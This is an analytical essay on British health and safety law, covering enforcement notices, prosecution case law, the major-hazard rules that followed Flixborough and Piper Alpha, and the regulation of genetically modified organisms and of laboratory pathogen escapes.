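If the factory seems to be breaking the law, a visiting inspector can serve an improvement notice without waiting for a code or an accident. The Robens committee proposed these notices, and HSE's *Types of notice* explains that each must identify the breach, give reasons and allow at least 21 days. An appeal suspends the notice. The notice also cannot demand more than the law requires, and without recognised standards it is hard to establish what the law requires for the resin process.

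A prohibition notice can stop the process altogether, and the inspector needs only a reasonable belief that the activity involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. The factory need not have broken any law or even started the machine. The notice can take effect immediately and stays in force during an appeal unless a tribunal suspends it. The Act originally allowed an immediate ban only if the risk was imminent, but Parliament has removed that condition. HSE's guidance now applies the power to exposures that gradually damage health as well as to sudden accidents. An inspector can therefore stop a new process before anyone has worked out how to make it safe, but must still be able to explain the danger.

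The firm can respond with better evidence. *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018) concerned a prohibition notice that inspectors served in 2013 after concluding that corrosion had made the stairways to an offshore installation's helicopter deck unsafe. Chevron appealed, and its tests showed that the metal was strong enough. The Supreme Court held that a tribunal may consider evidence that emerges after a notice is served, as long as it concerns conditions at the time of service. This would let an inspector act on a reasonable fear about the resin machine and let the factory overturn the notice by showing that the fear was mistaken. That rewards firms for investigating their own risks, but a large firm can often pay for tests that HSE or a smaller firm cannot afford.

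### Prosecution

Breaching the general duties is a crime. Designing Buildings' *Health and safety at work etc act 1974*, an online guide for the construction industry, gives the maximum penalties as two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Elliott and Appleby point out in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that sections 2, 3 and 6 carry criminal, not civil, sanctions, so an injured worker who wants compensation has to rely on other law, usually negligence.

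The prosecution does not have to show that anyone was hurt. In R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum (1993), inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in cooling towers at one of the museum's buildings, but nobody had fallen ill. The museum argued that the prosecution had to prove the bacteria had reached air that the public might breathe. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that "risk" means the possibility of danger. Lord Justice Steyn said that the museum's reading would make the Act much harder to enforce and seriously weaken one of its central parts. An inspector who finds flammable vapour collecting around the resin machine can likewise act before it ignites.

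By the time of a later legionella case, the danger was very well known and an approved code described it. 2 Hare Court (2019), a set of barristers' chambers, reports that the manufacturer Faltec pleaded guilty after an outbreak that put one victim in intensive care. The code included a warning about "dead legs", stretches of pipe where water stagnates. The judge placed the company's culpability at the top end of medium.

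In R v Chargot (2008), the House of Lords considered how much the prosecution must prove. A worker had died while driving a dumper truck on a construction site, and nobody established exactly how. His employer, the main contractor and a director argued that the prosecution should have to identify what each of them had done wrong. The Lords rejected this and upheld the convictions. Sections 2 and 3 require a result, so the prosecution has to show only that the defendant did not achieve it. LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008), a summary by a London solicitors' association, adds that prosecutors must still give defendants fair notice of the case against them. The ruling helps prosecutors when an accident involves a technology that outsiders do not understand, because they do not have to reconstruct exactly what went wrong.

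Section 40 of the 1974 Act then moves the burden of proof to the defendant, who must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. In February 1975 an MP asked the government to put this burden on the prosecution, but the employment minister Harold Walker refused. He said defendants should already have considered which precautions were practicable as part of their legal duty (Hansard, 1975). In Chargot the defendants argued that section 40 conflicted with the presumption of innocence, but the Lords found it proportionate. CaseMine's *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*, an automated summary of the judgment, lists as a supporting authority a case that justified such a burden where defendants had chosen to engage in regulated commercial activity.

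Section 40 suits a new technology well when the dispute is about safeguards, since the employer knows far more than the prosecutor about what it could have done. It is less useful when the dispute is about whether there was any danger, because the prosecution still has to prove a risk. Lord Hope said in Chargot that the Act is concerned with material risks that any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against. In R v Porter (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed a headmaster's conviction over a child hurt on steps at his school. According to Estates Gazette, the court took the view that the risk must be real, not fanciful or hypothetical. An injury can be strong evidence of a real risk. According to the trade magazine SHP, the Lords in Chargot accepted that prosecutors might need more evidence where nobody had been injured.

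So the factory's position depends on the hazard. If its vapour catches fire, the risk is obvious and the factory has to justify its precautions. If the vapour might cause disease in twenty years but nobody can yet show it, the prosecution may fail before the burden of proof shifts to the factory. The duty applies from the first day, but inspectors and prosecutors may be unable to enforce it against a hidden hazard until research provides the evidence.

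Baker v Quantum Clothing (2011), the case about noise in knitting factories, shows how courts may judge firms during that interval. The Supreme Court held by three to two that whether a workplace was "safe" depended on what a reasonable employer could have foreseen at the time. The two dissenting judges thought that a workplace that damaged people's hearing was unsafe whatever employers knew, and that knowledge mattered only to whether precautions were reasonably practicable. Under the majority's view, an injured worker must show that the danger was foreseeable, whereas the dissenters would have required the employer to show that it was not.

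Baker was a compensation claim under the Factories Act, so it does not settle how a criminal court would apply the 1974 Act. If a court followed the majority in Baker, the resin's manufacturer would find it harder than the factory to plead ignorance, because section 6 had required the manufacturer to do the research.

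## Flixborough, Piper Alpha and the addition of permissions for major hazards

An explosion at a large chemical plant can kill dozens of people, including people who live nearby. British law therefore requires more of operators whose sites could cause such a disaster. As well as meeting the general duties, they must explain in writing how they will prevent a major accident, and some may not operate until a regulator accepts the explanation. Most of this law followed the disasters at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

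### The bypass pipe at Flixborough

The Flixborough works in Lincolnshire made a raw material for nylon. Its operator, Nypro, belonged jointly to Dutch State Mines and the National Coal Board. The process blew air through cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a row of six reactors at 155°C. Cyclohexane normally boils below this temperature and stayed liquid only because it was under pressure, so a large leak would quickly turn into a cloud of vapour.

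In March 1974 staff found a crack in the fifth reactor. They removed the reactor and joined the fourth to the sixth with a 20-inch pipe so that production could continue. Turney reports in *Flixborough*, a review written forty years later, that the crack was 1.8 metres long and went through the reactor wall, yet managers restarted the plant without finding the cause or stripping down the other reactors to inspect them. The two openings were at different heights, so the pipe needed a dog-leg bend. It was supported by scaffolding and connected at each end to bellows, flexible joints designed only for forces along their length. Pressure inside the bent pipe pushed the bellows sideways. According to HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, nobody drew the design, calculated the forces on the bend or tested the new pipework under pressure.

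The pipe gave way on the afternoon of Saturday 1 June, and the escaping vapour exploded. The blast killed 28 workers, 18 of them in the control room, and injured 36 others on the site and 53 people outside it. *Major Hazards*, a history by the HSE official Williams, puts the number of damaged houses, shops and factories at 1,821. More people would have died on a weekday, when staff would have been in the main office block. According to HSE's summary, a fire on a smaller pipe nearby may have caused the rupture, but the official court of inquiry dismissed that theory as highly improbable.

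Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act about two months after the Flixborough explosion, and it came fully into operation only in April 1975. The explosion therefore exposed a gap in the older law, not a failure of the general duties. Presenting the inquiry's findings to the Commons, the employment minister Harold Walker said he was "astonished" that no regulations seemed to cover pressurised processes of this kind (Hansard, 1975). A general duty would have covered the bypass pipe from the day it was fitted, in line with the argument from coverage.

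The disaster fits the argument from knowledge less well. Nypro's works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left and had not been replaced. The senior staff were chemical engineers, and the court found that none of them could recognise what was "in essence a simple engineering problem". They could have consulted the Coal Board's mechanical engineers but did not. Because nobody at Nypro noticed the risk, the firm could not weigh it against the cost of reducing it.

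Outside experts did not fully understand the danger either. The court remarked that little information existed about when a vapour cloud in the open air would explode. In 1968, engineers had published a way to estimate the force of such explosions, but few people used it. Turney adds that the methods available in 2005 could not at first account for the damage from an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot.

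### Fifteen years to the last safety report

The Chief Inspector of Factories had drawn attention to the potential danger of large chemical plants in his annual report for 1967, and the Robens committee had called for a special unit to deal with such hazards. After Flixborough the new safety authorities set up a group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, which proposed a strategy in three parts:

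- **Identification:** operators would tell the authorities if they held more than a set quantity of certain dangerous substances.
- **Prevention and control:** operators would work out what could go wrong and take suitable precautions.
- **Mitigation:** planners would keep homes away from dangerous sites, and operators and local authorities would prepare for emergencies.

Walker said the committee would consider what conditions licences should contain if ministers decided to require them. In 1979 the committee advised against strongly interventionist licensing. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996), a lecture by the judge who investigated Piper Alpha, explains that the committee thought such schemes tended to move responsibility from the operator to the regulator and to discourage innovation. The committee preferred "supervised self-regulation", in which the operator devises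 the precautions and the regulator examines them.

The first step was to identify hazardous sites, and regulations made in 1982 required operators to notify HSE of them. *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards*, a paper by the HSE official Barrell, put the number at about 1,750. HSE then planned to require operators of the larger sites to submit detailed hazard surveys. But the European Community was preparing its own law after several accidents, including one at Seveso in Italy in 1976 that contaminated almost 2,000 hectares with highly toxic chemicals. Britain put its plan aside and negotiated what became the Seveso Directive of 1982.

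The Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 (CIMAH) put the directive into British law. Operators of the most hazardous sites had to send HSE a written safety report that identified possible major accidents and described the measures to prevent them and limit their effects. They also had to plan for emergencies and inform people living nearby. Operators of new sites had to submit the report at least three months before starting operations, but operators of existing sites had until July 1989.

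The regulations came ten years after Flixborough, and the last reports were not due for another five. The Robens committee had complained that a regulation took five years on average under the old system. Supporters of general duties can reply that the duties applied throughout this period, and Walker told MPs that inspectors could use them to enforce their advice while officials drafted new rules. That is a good reason to have a general duty in place before a hazard becomes urgent.

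But the delay also weakens the argument from lag, because CIMAH let operators choose their own safeguards instead of setting detailed technical rules, and it still took twice as long as the old average. The time went on expert reports and on negotiations in Brussels, which the Labour MP John Prescott blamed for holding up action in Britain. Goal-setting law need not specify a valve or a wall thickness, but legislators still have to agree who must do what, and by when.

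CIMAH also depended on fixed quantities of named substances, which raised the problems the Robens committee had associated with detailed rules. Barrell pointed out that 24 tonnes of butane are hardly less dangerous than 26 tonnes stored in the same way, though a threshold might fall between them. In a Commons debate in early 1985, Prescott complained that although an early study had identified 5,000 sites needing control, the 1982 regulations covered 1,600 and only 250 would have to produce safety reports. The minister, Peter Bottomley, answered that the notification rules and the 1974 Act still applied to the rest.

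Another MP, Richard Caborn, described a fire two months earlier at a Sheffield warehouse that held about 70 tonnes of chemicals. About 100 firefighters had fallen ill. The chief fire officer had found no breach of existing legislation, and local officials said CIMAH would not have covered the building.

The Community revised some of the directive's thresholds after the gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984, and extended the directive to many more storage sites after a warehouse fire in Switzerland in 1986. Williams explains that the Community then proposed replacing most of the 178 named substances with broad categories such as "highly flammable", leaving about 37 on the list. A new substance would come under the law as soon as officials classified it as dangerous, without an amendment to the list.

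Britain adopted the revised system in the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999 (COMAH), which it replaced with a new version in 2015. The change supports a limited form of the argument from lag, since a law that describes a type of hazard goes out of date more slowly than one that lists examples. Somebody must still test and classify each new substance.

### Piper Alpha and the accepted safety case

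Offshore safety law developed separately. After the drilling rig Sea Gem collapsed in the 1960s, Parliament passed an Act in 1971 under which ministers made detailed regulations for offshore installations. The general duties of the 1974 Act also applied offshore from 1977, but CIMAH did not. The Department of Energy inspected the installations. In 1980 a committee under J. H. Burgoyne recommended a goal-setting approach and a single safety agency. The government kept responsibility with the Department of Energy, as most of the committee advised, but the opposition charged that ministers did virtually nothing about the main recommendations before 1988 (Hansard, 1990).

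On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression area of Piper Alpha started a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen's public inquiry blamed poor communication and weak management by the operator, Occidental. Many of the men died in the accommodation block, and Cullen thought far fewer might have died there if someone had told them to get out by any means they could.

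One suspected failure was in the system of permits to work, the documents that tell staff which equipment is under repair. That system had also broken down in an earlier fatal accident, for which Occidental had been prosecuted and fined. The government's inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, but Cullen concluded that they paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. The Labour spokesman Frank Dobson said the energy department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, replied that the total number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60.

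Cullen recommended that new offshore regulations mainly set goals. In his lecture he contrasted Flixborough with the Hartley Colliery disaster of 1862, in which a broken beam blocked the mine's only shaft and 204 men suffocated. Parliament responded by requiring every seam to have at least two exits, a single remedy that suited every mine. Major accidents at modern plants often result from several faults that happen to coincide, and the same combination is unlikely to recur. Cullen therefore wanted operators to search their own installations for such possible combinations. He also shared the Robens committee's main objections to very detailed rules.

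Lord Cullen did not want to abolish fixed rules. In 1989, about a year after the disaster and before his inquiry reported, the government required emergency shutdown valves on offshore pipelines because gas from the pipelines had fed the fire. The safety case regulations took effect only in 1993 and gave existing installations until November 1995 to obtain acceptance. A prescriptive rule can be faster when officials already know the remedy.

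The offshore safety case must show that the operator has identified all major hazards, has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and has adequate systems for managing and auditing safety. The installation cannot lawfully operate until HSE, which took over offshore regulation in 1991, accepts the case. CIMAH had not required acceptance, although HSE could keep asking for more information. Barrell, who then headed HSE's offshore division, argues in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that it would make no sense to demand proof of safety and then not decide whether the proof was good enough. He adds that offshore workers need extra assurance because they are isolated and a fire can spread to them quickly.

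Under the general duties alone, an employer has to justify its precautions in court only after an inspector finds a fault or somebody is hurt. An offshore operator has to justify them before it starts, because the regulator must first accept its safety case. The safety case then binds the operator, which can be prosecuted for failing to follow the procedures in it.

To fund this scrutiny, the government planned to raise the offshore safety budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95, and HSE aimed to increase the division's staff from about 100 to 400. By March 1995 HSE had raised 13 problems that operators had to resolve before acceptance and another 575 that might have prevented it, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Changes that followed included new equipment and better fire protection for escape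 routes.

The evaluation also offers some support for the old worry that permissions make it less clear who is responsible. In a survey of about 1,100 offshore workers, more than a fifth thought that HSE was responsible for producing safety cases. The survey did not show that managers shared this confusion. In addition, 72% of the workers said that requiring an accepted case made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks.

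Operators broadly welcomed the new approach. Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* notes that their trade association had proposed formal safety assessments and a single regulator. But the academic Charles Woolfson argues in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy* that companies dismissed specific targets as old-fashioned and used the idea of goal-setting to keep wide discretion. HSE's evaluation gives his argument some support, since the drawback managers mentioned most often was a possible return to prescription.

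### What happened to offshore leaks

The evaluation put the cost of the safety case regulations at between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. It also compared risk estimates from the safety cases of 13 installations. The estimates implied a total of four deaths a year before the operators' planned improvements and 1.19 after them, a fall of about 70%. Three older platforms accounted for most of the reduction. These figures were predictions, not counts of deaths, and HSE warned that other laws, business decisions and the shock of Piper Alpha had probably contributed to the reduction.

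Disasters like Piper Alpha are too rare to show a trend, so regulators also count leaks of oil and gas, known as hydrocarbon releases. They class each one as minor, significant or major by its potential to cause a fire or explosion. The figures below come from an HSE announcement reproduced in WiredGov's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2* (2003), from Energy Voice, from HSE's quarterly report for 2021, which includes the 2020 figures, and from its *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026).

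| Period | Major | Significant | All releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997/98 | 13 | 139 | 218 |
| 2001/02 | 4 | 109 | 241 |
| 2018 | 6 | 20 | about 100 |
| 2019 (ten not yet classified) | 3 | 28 | 126 |
| 2020 | 0 | 39 | 94 |
| 2025 | 0 | 19 | 67 |

Serious leaks have become much less common, and there has been no major release since 2019. But the records begin in October 1992, only months before the safety case regulations took effect, so they cannot show how common leaks were under the old system. The total also depends on what companies report. HSE suspected that better reporting explained a surge in minor leaks around 2000. The total fell by 25 from 2024 to 2025, but most of the difference came from leaks that operators reported only because of a European directive. Without those, the number fell from 62 to 56.

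The amount of offshore work also affects the count, and Covid-19 reduced activity in 2020. Industry campaigns may also have contributed to the long-term fall. Offshore Energy's *O&G UK reports decrease in reportable hydrocarbon releases* describes a 49% drop over three years to March 2013, against the industry's own target of 50%. The figures are consistent with the safety case having worked, but they do not isolate its effect from those of other factors.

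An accepted safety case does not guarantee good practice either. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) reports that inspectors still find serious failings in isolation, the work of sealing off equipment from oil and gas before anyone opens it. HSE calls such failures one of the main causes of offshore leaks.

### When HSE requires permission today

HSE uses permissioning for work that involves significant hazard, risk or public concern. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* gives two examples: a risk that one event or a linked series could kill several people, and a risk of widespread and serious harm to health. Because public concern is one of the criteria, the decision to use permissioning need not rest on a calculation of risk alone.

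The permission can take several forms. Offshore operators need an accepted safety case. Firms need a licence to manufacture or store explosives or to strip asbestos. Some products, such as pesticides, need approval. HSE's policy also covers the safety reports that COMAH requires from "upper-tier" chemical sites. These reports must show that the operator can control the risk of a major accident.

The regulator needs enough expertise to judge each application for a permission. Cullen noted that licensing places a heavy responsibility on the licensing body, and that the threat to withdraw a licence is powerful but blunt. The inquiry into the Sea Gem had found that withdrawing the licence was the only sanction available to enforce safety procedures on the rig. Under modern permissioning, HSE can also rely on the general duties, issue notices and prosecute.

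### Did the general duties fail?

Critics of flexible law can argue that Britain had to add permissions after general duties proved insufficient for catastrophic risks. Defenders can answer that permissions were always part of the Robens plan.

Flixborough happened before the general duties existed, so it does not support the critics. Piper Alpha gives them a better case, because the duties had applied offshore for eleven years and neither they nor an earlier prosecution had made Occidental fix its safety management. But detailed regulations had applied as well, and the inspectorate was weak, so we cannot tell from the disaster which part of the system was at fault. Cullen recommended making more of the law goal-setting and having a regulator check the results, and he kept reasonable practicability as the standard. His conclusions count against trusting operators to meet a general duty without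 checks, but not against the duty itself.

The texts mostly support the defenders, although the Robens plan left room for permissions more than it supplied them. The Robens report recommended licensing for particularly hazardous materials and central control of dangerous substances, and the 1974 Act included powers to do both. But the Act did not require ministers to use those powers, and the methods Britain adopted were not in the report. The written safety report came from the Advisory Committee and the Seveso Directive, and compulsory acceptance offshore came from Cullen.

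If permissions were always part of the plan, as the defenders say, then the safety record of chemical plants and oil platforms since the 1980s is evidence for general duties combined with permissions and specialist inspectors, not for general duties alone. The timing also weakens their case. The factory inspectorate had publicised the danger of large chemical plants seven years before Flixborough, and the Burgoyne committee had recommended changes offshore eight years before Piper Alpha. Despite these warnings, the government created the stronger controls only after the disasters.

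## Genetically modified organisms in laboratories and factories

Britain began to control genetic modification before anyone knew whether it was dangerous. In the early 1970s scientists learned to move genes from one organism into another. A team led by the American biochemist Paul Berg was working with DNA from a monkey virus that carries tumour genes. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned that those genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that most laboratories used and that also lives in the human gut. Nobody had fallen ill, but Britain had voluntary controls by 1976 and legal ones by 1978. By contrast, it strengthened its law on chemical plants and oil platforms only after disasters.

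### From moratorium to notification

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to pause the experiments that most worried the group. Taylor, who was secretary to HSE's advisory committee on genetic modification, recalls in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* (about 1991) that Britain's Medical Research Council told its staff to comply and that the research councils set up a review within a month. He calls it unusual for people to ask for a halt to their own work, since most progress in safety has followed a disaster.

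A working party under the botanist Lord Ashby published the review in January 1975. The members concluded that the hazards were less serious than some of them had first thought, and that work should continue under strict safeguards. They wanted a code of practice and a central advisory service, but thought a statutory system would be unreasonably difficult to introduce. The government was less sure about leaving the riskiest experiments to voluntary control. According to Hansard, the education secretary, Fred Mulley, appointed another working party in August 1975 and asked scientists to postpone those experiments until it had given its advice.

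Sir Robert Williams, who directed the Public Health Laboratory Service, chaired the new group. Its August 1976 report set out a code with four levels of containment. It recommended that laboratories carry out experiments only with the knowledge and agreement of a central advisory group, which would judge proposals case by case. The system would be voluntary at first so that it could take effect at once. But according to Hansard, the report also recommended regulations under the 1974 Act to make notification compulsory.

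The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) first met that December. Huzair (2020), in *Risk and regulatory culture*, lists its intended membership as eight scientific and medical experts, four people representing the public interest, four trade unionists, two employers' representatives and one member for the universities. The regulations took longer. The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, had proposed a definition of genetic manipulation so broad that it included techniques geneticists had used for years without harm. *New Scientist* reported "gloom, anger and fear" among researchers and thought whoever wrote the definition had no idea what genetic engineering was.

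The final regulations, which took effect in August 1978, required laboratories to notify GMAG and HSE of their work. When an MP asked why the regulations did not also control the use of modified organisms, the employment minister John Grant replied that the 1974 Act already provided the means to protect workers and the public from them (Hansard, 1978).

Grant replied that the general duties already covered the work in practice, and Taylor similarly describes HSE's basic premise as being that there was "nothing special" about the technology. HSE learned through notification where the work was going on, which the general duties alone do not ensure. GMAG's guidance, written in advance by experts, gave inspectors a standard for judging whether a laboratory was complying with the Act.

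The regulations soon went out of date. They covered the making of a modified organism but not its later use in a factory or a field, and Taylor says a decade of progress had overtaken their definition of genetic manipulation. HSE relied on voluntary notification for large-scale use and release until new regulations replaced them in 1989. This supports the argument that regulation lags behind technology, since even a law that required little more than notification had to define the technology, and the definition lasted about ten years. It also shows the value of having a general duty in force until specific rules are updated.

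### Who relaxed the controls

Taylor attributes the relaxation of the 1980s to "calm consideration" of experience around the world. Laboratories had also made the work safer by using disabled strains of bacteria that could not survive outside. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that after ten years many people thought the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated.

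Huzair's history gives more weight to politics and commerce. In 1978 GMAG proposed a scheme, initiated by the biologist Sydney Brenner, for ranking experiments. It scored an organism on whether it could reach a person, whether the inserted gene would be active in the body, and how much damage the result could do. Employers wanted parity with the American guidelines, while the unions wanted to keep GMAG's controls. William Henderson, who became chairman in January 1979, promised scientists fewer delays and refused to give the union members time to consult their organisations. By March, GMAG's criteria were very close to the American ones. Notification had been compulsory for only seven months, so British experience under the regulations can have contributed little to that change.

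The Conservative government elected in 1979 regarded biotechnology as a promising industry. When it decided to abolish GMAG, the minister Peter Brooke cited a growing expert consensus that the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared", according to Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*. A new committee under the Health and Safety Commission took over in 1984, with members from employers and unions but none from public interest groups. The 1989 regulations then let firms report low-risk industrial work once a year, after the event, instead of notifying each project in advance. They also tightened the rules on how firms reached their decisions by making risk assessments and local safety committees compulsory.

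A small circle of scientists, officials, employers and unions therefore decided how much evidence was enough. The Official Secrets Act bound GMAG's members until July 1978, and one professor complained in 1979 that the group reached decisions with "all the openness of a papal enclave". Scientific opinion and commercial interest both favoured looser rules, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The experts' main judgement has held up better than their method, the Brenner scheme. University of York safety guidance tells researchers to stop using the scheme because it often did not reliably indicate the containment an experiment needed, especially once modifications became more complex.

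### The four classes

The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 now govern laboratory and factory work with these organisms in Great Britain. "Contained use" means work in which physical, chemical or biological barriers limit the organisms' contact with people and the environment.

Those responsible for the work must have its risks assessed before it starts. For micro-organisms, the assessor considers the organism that receives the new gene, the gene itself, the vector that carries it in, and the organism that results. The assessor estimates how severe and how likely any harm would be, sets a provisional level of risk, and adjusts it for the activity and its surroundings. The assessor then chooses containment measures from a table in the regulations, and these measures determine the class of the activity. The laboratory must review the assessment immediately if there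 is reason to doubt it, and keep the record for at least ten years after the work stops.

The table below gives examples of the laboratory measures. The numbers of centres come from HSE's *Consolidation of the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2000* (2014), an assessment of the new regulations' likely costs and benefits.

| Class and risk | Examples of required measures | Before work starts | Centres, August 2013 |
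|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none or negligible | Easily cleaned benches, protective clothing | HSE acknowledges notification of the premises | 342 |
| 2: low | Restricted access, biohazard sign, steam steriliser in the building | Notification of the project, with a 45-day wait if the premises are new to this class | 179 |
| 3: moderate | Isolated suite that staff can seal and fumigate, filters on outgoing air if the organism spreads through the air | Written consent | 71 |
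| 4: high | Entry by airlock, filters on air in both directions, complete change of clothing | Written consent | 6 |

A separate table for factories requires them, from level 2 upwards, to keep live organisms in a closed system and kill them before removing bulk fluid from it. From level 3 upwards, the surrounding area must be able to hold a spill of the system's entire contents. Modified animals and plants are outside the four classes, but a laboratory must give notice if they would be more dangerous to people than their unmodified parents.

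### A worked example

Suppose a university laboratory that has never used modified organisms wants to add a fluorescent protein gene to a food-poisoning strain of *Salmonella* so that researchers can track the bacteria under a microscope. The strain cannot go in Class 1, which is generally open only to organisms that are unlikely to cause disease. The gene makes the bacteria glow but adds no harmful property, so the provisional risk is the same as for the unmodified strain. The assessor rates that risk as low because people usually catch *Salmonella* by swallowing it and the illness is treatable.

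The assessor then selects easily cleaned benches, restricted access, a biohazard sign, gloves and a steam steriliser in the building, and finds the lowest containment level at which the table requires each one. This is level 1 for the benches and level 2 for the other measures. The highest of these levels applies to the whole project, so the project needs level 2 containment and is therefore in class 2. If the assessor had also decided that the laboratory needed filters on its outgoing air, which the table first requires at level 3, the project would have been in class 3.

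A genetic modification safety committee must advise on the assessment, because the project is above class 1. The laboratory can then notify the premises and the project together. HSE has ten working days to acknowledge receipt, and work may begin 45 days after the acknowledgement arrives unless the regulator (HSE acting jointly with ministers) has refused. The regulator can also agree to an earlier start. The process takes about two months at most, not counting time the laboratory spends answering questions. Later class 2 projects at the same premises can start as soon as HSE acknowledges them.

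A laboratory cannot start class 3 work until it has written consent. The regulator has 90 days to decide on a first application and 45 days on later ones, and must consider comments anyone sends within the first 30 days.

### Goals, fixed rules and permissions

The regulations combine goals, fixed rules and permissions. The goal is to reduce risk to the lowest level that is reasonably practicable. This duty applies in every class, and even to some older techniques that the rest of the regulations exempt, such as causing mutations without inserting new DNA. Fixed rules include the airlock required at containment level 4 and the ban on pipetting by mouth. Some entries in the containment tables are also goals, such as controlling aerosols "so as to minimise" their spread. Work in classes 3 and 4 needs written consent, and the regulator can refuse a class 2 project during its waiting period.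 It can also suspend or end any notified work at any time.

The fixed rules also let a laboratory omit a measure in the table if its assessment shows that the measure is unnecessary or impracticable, but only after the regulator agrees in writing. An employer who departs from an approved code of practice, by contrast, can act first and justify the decision later. The Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report* quotes an example that HSE's Paul Logan gave MPs. Prions, the infectious proteins that cause diseases such as BSE, do not spread through the air and resist fumigation, so a level 3 laboratory that handles them may get consent to omit the measures designed for airborne organisms. Logan considered this a strength because it made applicants think about what they were going to do.

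The 2014 revision also replaced a fixed rule with a goal. Laboratories used to have to incinerate animal carcasses, but now they must inactivate the modified organisms in them by any method they can show to work. HSE expected greater flexibility over waste to save about £550,000 over ten years. The definition of genetic modification has lasted better than the 1978 one. HSE says in *What's new about the 2014 regulations?* that it largely covers synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and systems, and is likely to continue to for the foreseeable future.

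### Why release falls under other law

A law built on containment is of little use for modified crops planted in open fields, where there is no barrier to maintain. The possible harms also differ, and Taylor lists fears that modified organisms might displace natural species or pass resistance to weedkillers on to wild relatives of crops. The 1974 Act protects people, not ecosystems, and officials had to use separate powers under European Community legislation even for the environmental parts of the 2014 regulations.

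HSE handled early releases of genetically modified organisms, first under a voluntary scheme and then under the 1989 regulations, which required 90 days' notice. A 1990 European directive required consent for each release. Britain implemented it mainly through the Environmental Protection Act 1990, and the environment department, Defra, is now responsible for releases in England. Taylor thought that knowledge about releases in 1990 was roughly where knowledge about laboratory work had been in 1976. A general duty therefore applies to every new technology, but only to the kinds of harm that Parliament had in mind, a limit that supporters of the argument from coverage seldom mention.

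### Smallpox in Birmingham

Scientists published their first warning about genetic modification in September 1973. Within five years, and before any known injury, Britain had expert review, a written standard and compulsory notification. It later loosened the controls without a new Act. This history cannot show how well such a system contains a large hazard, because the danger that scientists feared in 1974 may have been small from the start. If it was, much weaker controls might have produced the same result. Laboratories that handle dangerous natural microbes are a harder test of this kind of regulation.

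In August 1978, the month the genetic manipulation regulations took effect, doctors diagnosed smallpox in Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school. She died on 11 September. The last known natural case had occurred in Somalia ten months before her diagnosis. Parker worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory, and the official investigators had "no doubt" that she had caught a strain used there (Shooter, 1980, *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*). They could not establish how, but thought the virus might have travelled through a service duct to a room where she made telephone calls, or that a visitor might have carried it to her.

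The danger was already known. Smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973, leading to two deaths, and a committee had then drawn up a code of practice. The code recommended offering regular vaccination to staff in departments that shared a building with a smallpox laboratory. Birmingham adopted this recommendation in 1973 but did not pursue it vigorously, and Parker had last been vaccinated in 1966. The general duties of the 1974 Act applied to the university. The Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, an expert body, had inspected the laboratory in 1976 and recommended its approval. When the World Health Organization inspected the laboratory in May 1978, it did not fully meet the organisation's conditions.

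The advisory group's scheme was voluntary, although the working party that proposed it had expected legal powers to follow. So by August 1978 a laboratory had to notify HSE before inserting a gene into a harmless bacterium, but specific controls on work with smallpox still depended on cooperation. Even crossing two poxviruses by growing them together fell outside the legal definition of genetic manipulation. The government had acted faster on genetic manipulation, a conjectural hazard that was attracting public attention, than on laboratory smallpox, which had recently killed people.

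HSE prosecuted the university under section 2 of the 1974 Act, which covers employees, but the magistrates dismissed the case. In a foreword to Shooter's report, the social services secretary, Patrick Jenkin, noted that witnesses had vigorously contested the investigators' findings and that the route of infection remained unexplained. The university took the result as proof that it was in no way at fault. Because the magistrates did not publish their reasons, nobody can say whether the uncertainty about the route decided the case. The House of Lords later held in Chargot that prosecutors need not identify exactly what an employer did wrong, which might have helped the prosecution. The 1979 case did not settle what the general duty had required of the university.

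### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright

Foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly contagious among cattle, broke out in Surrey on 3 August 2007. The government's Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine company Merial both worked at nearby Pirbright. VetClick's *Leaky Drain Led To Foot And Mouth Outbreak* (2007) quotes HSE's findings that live virus could have entered the site's drains and that contaminated waste water had probably leaked into the soil.

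Unlike the Birmingham laboratory, Pirbright operated under a compulsory licence, but this did not prevent the release. Defra issued the licences and inspected the laboratories, but it was also a major customer for their research and diagnostic work, according to The Cattle Site's *Publication Of Reports Into Foot And Mouth Outbreak In Surrey*. It therefore had an interest in the work it was licensing.

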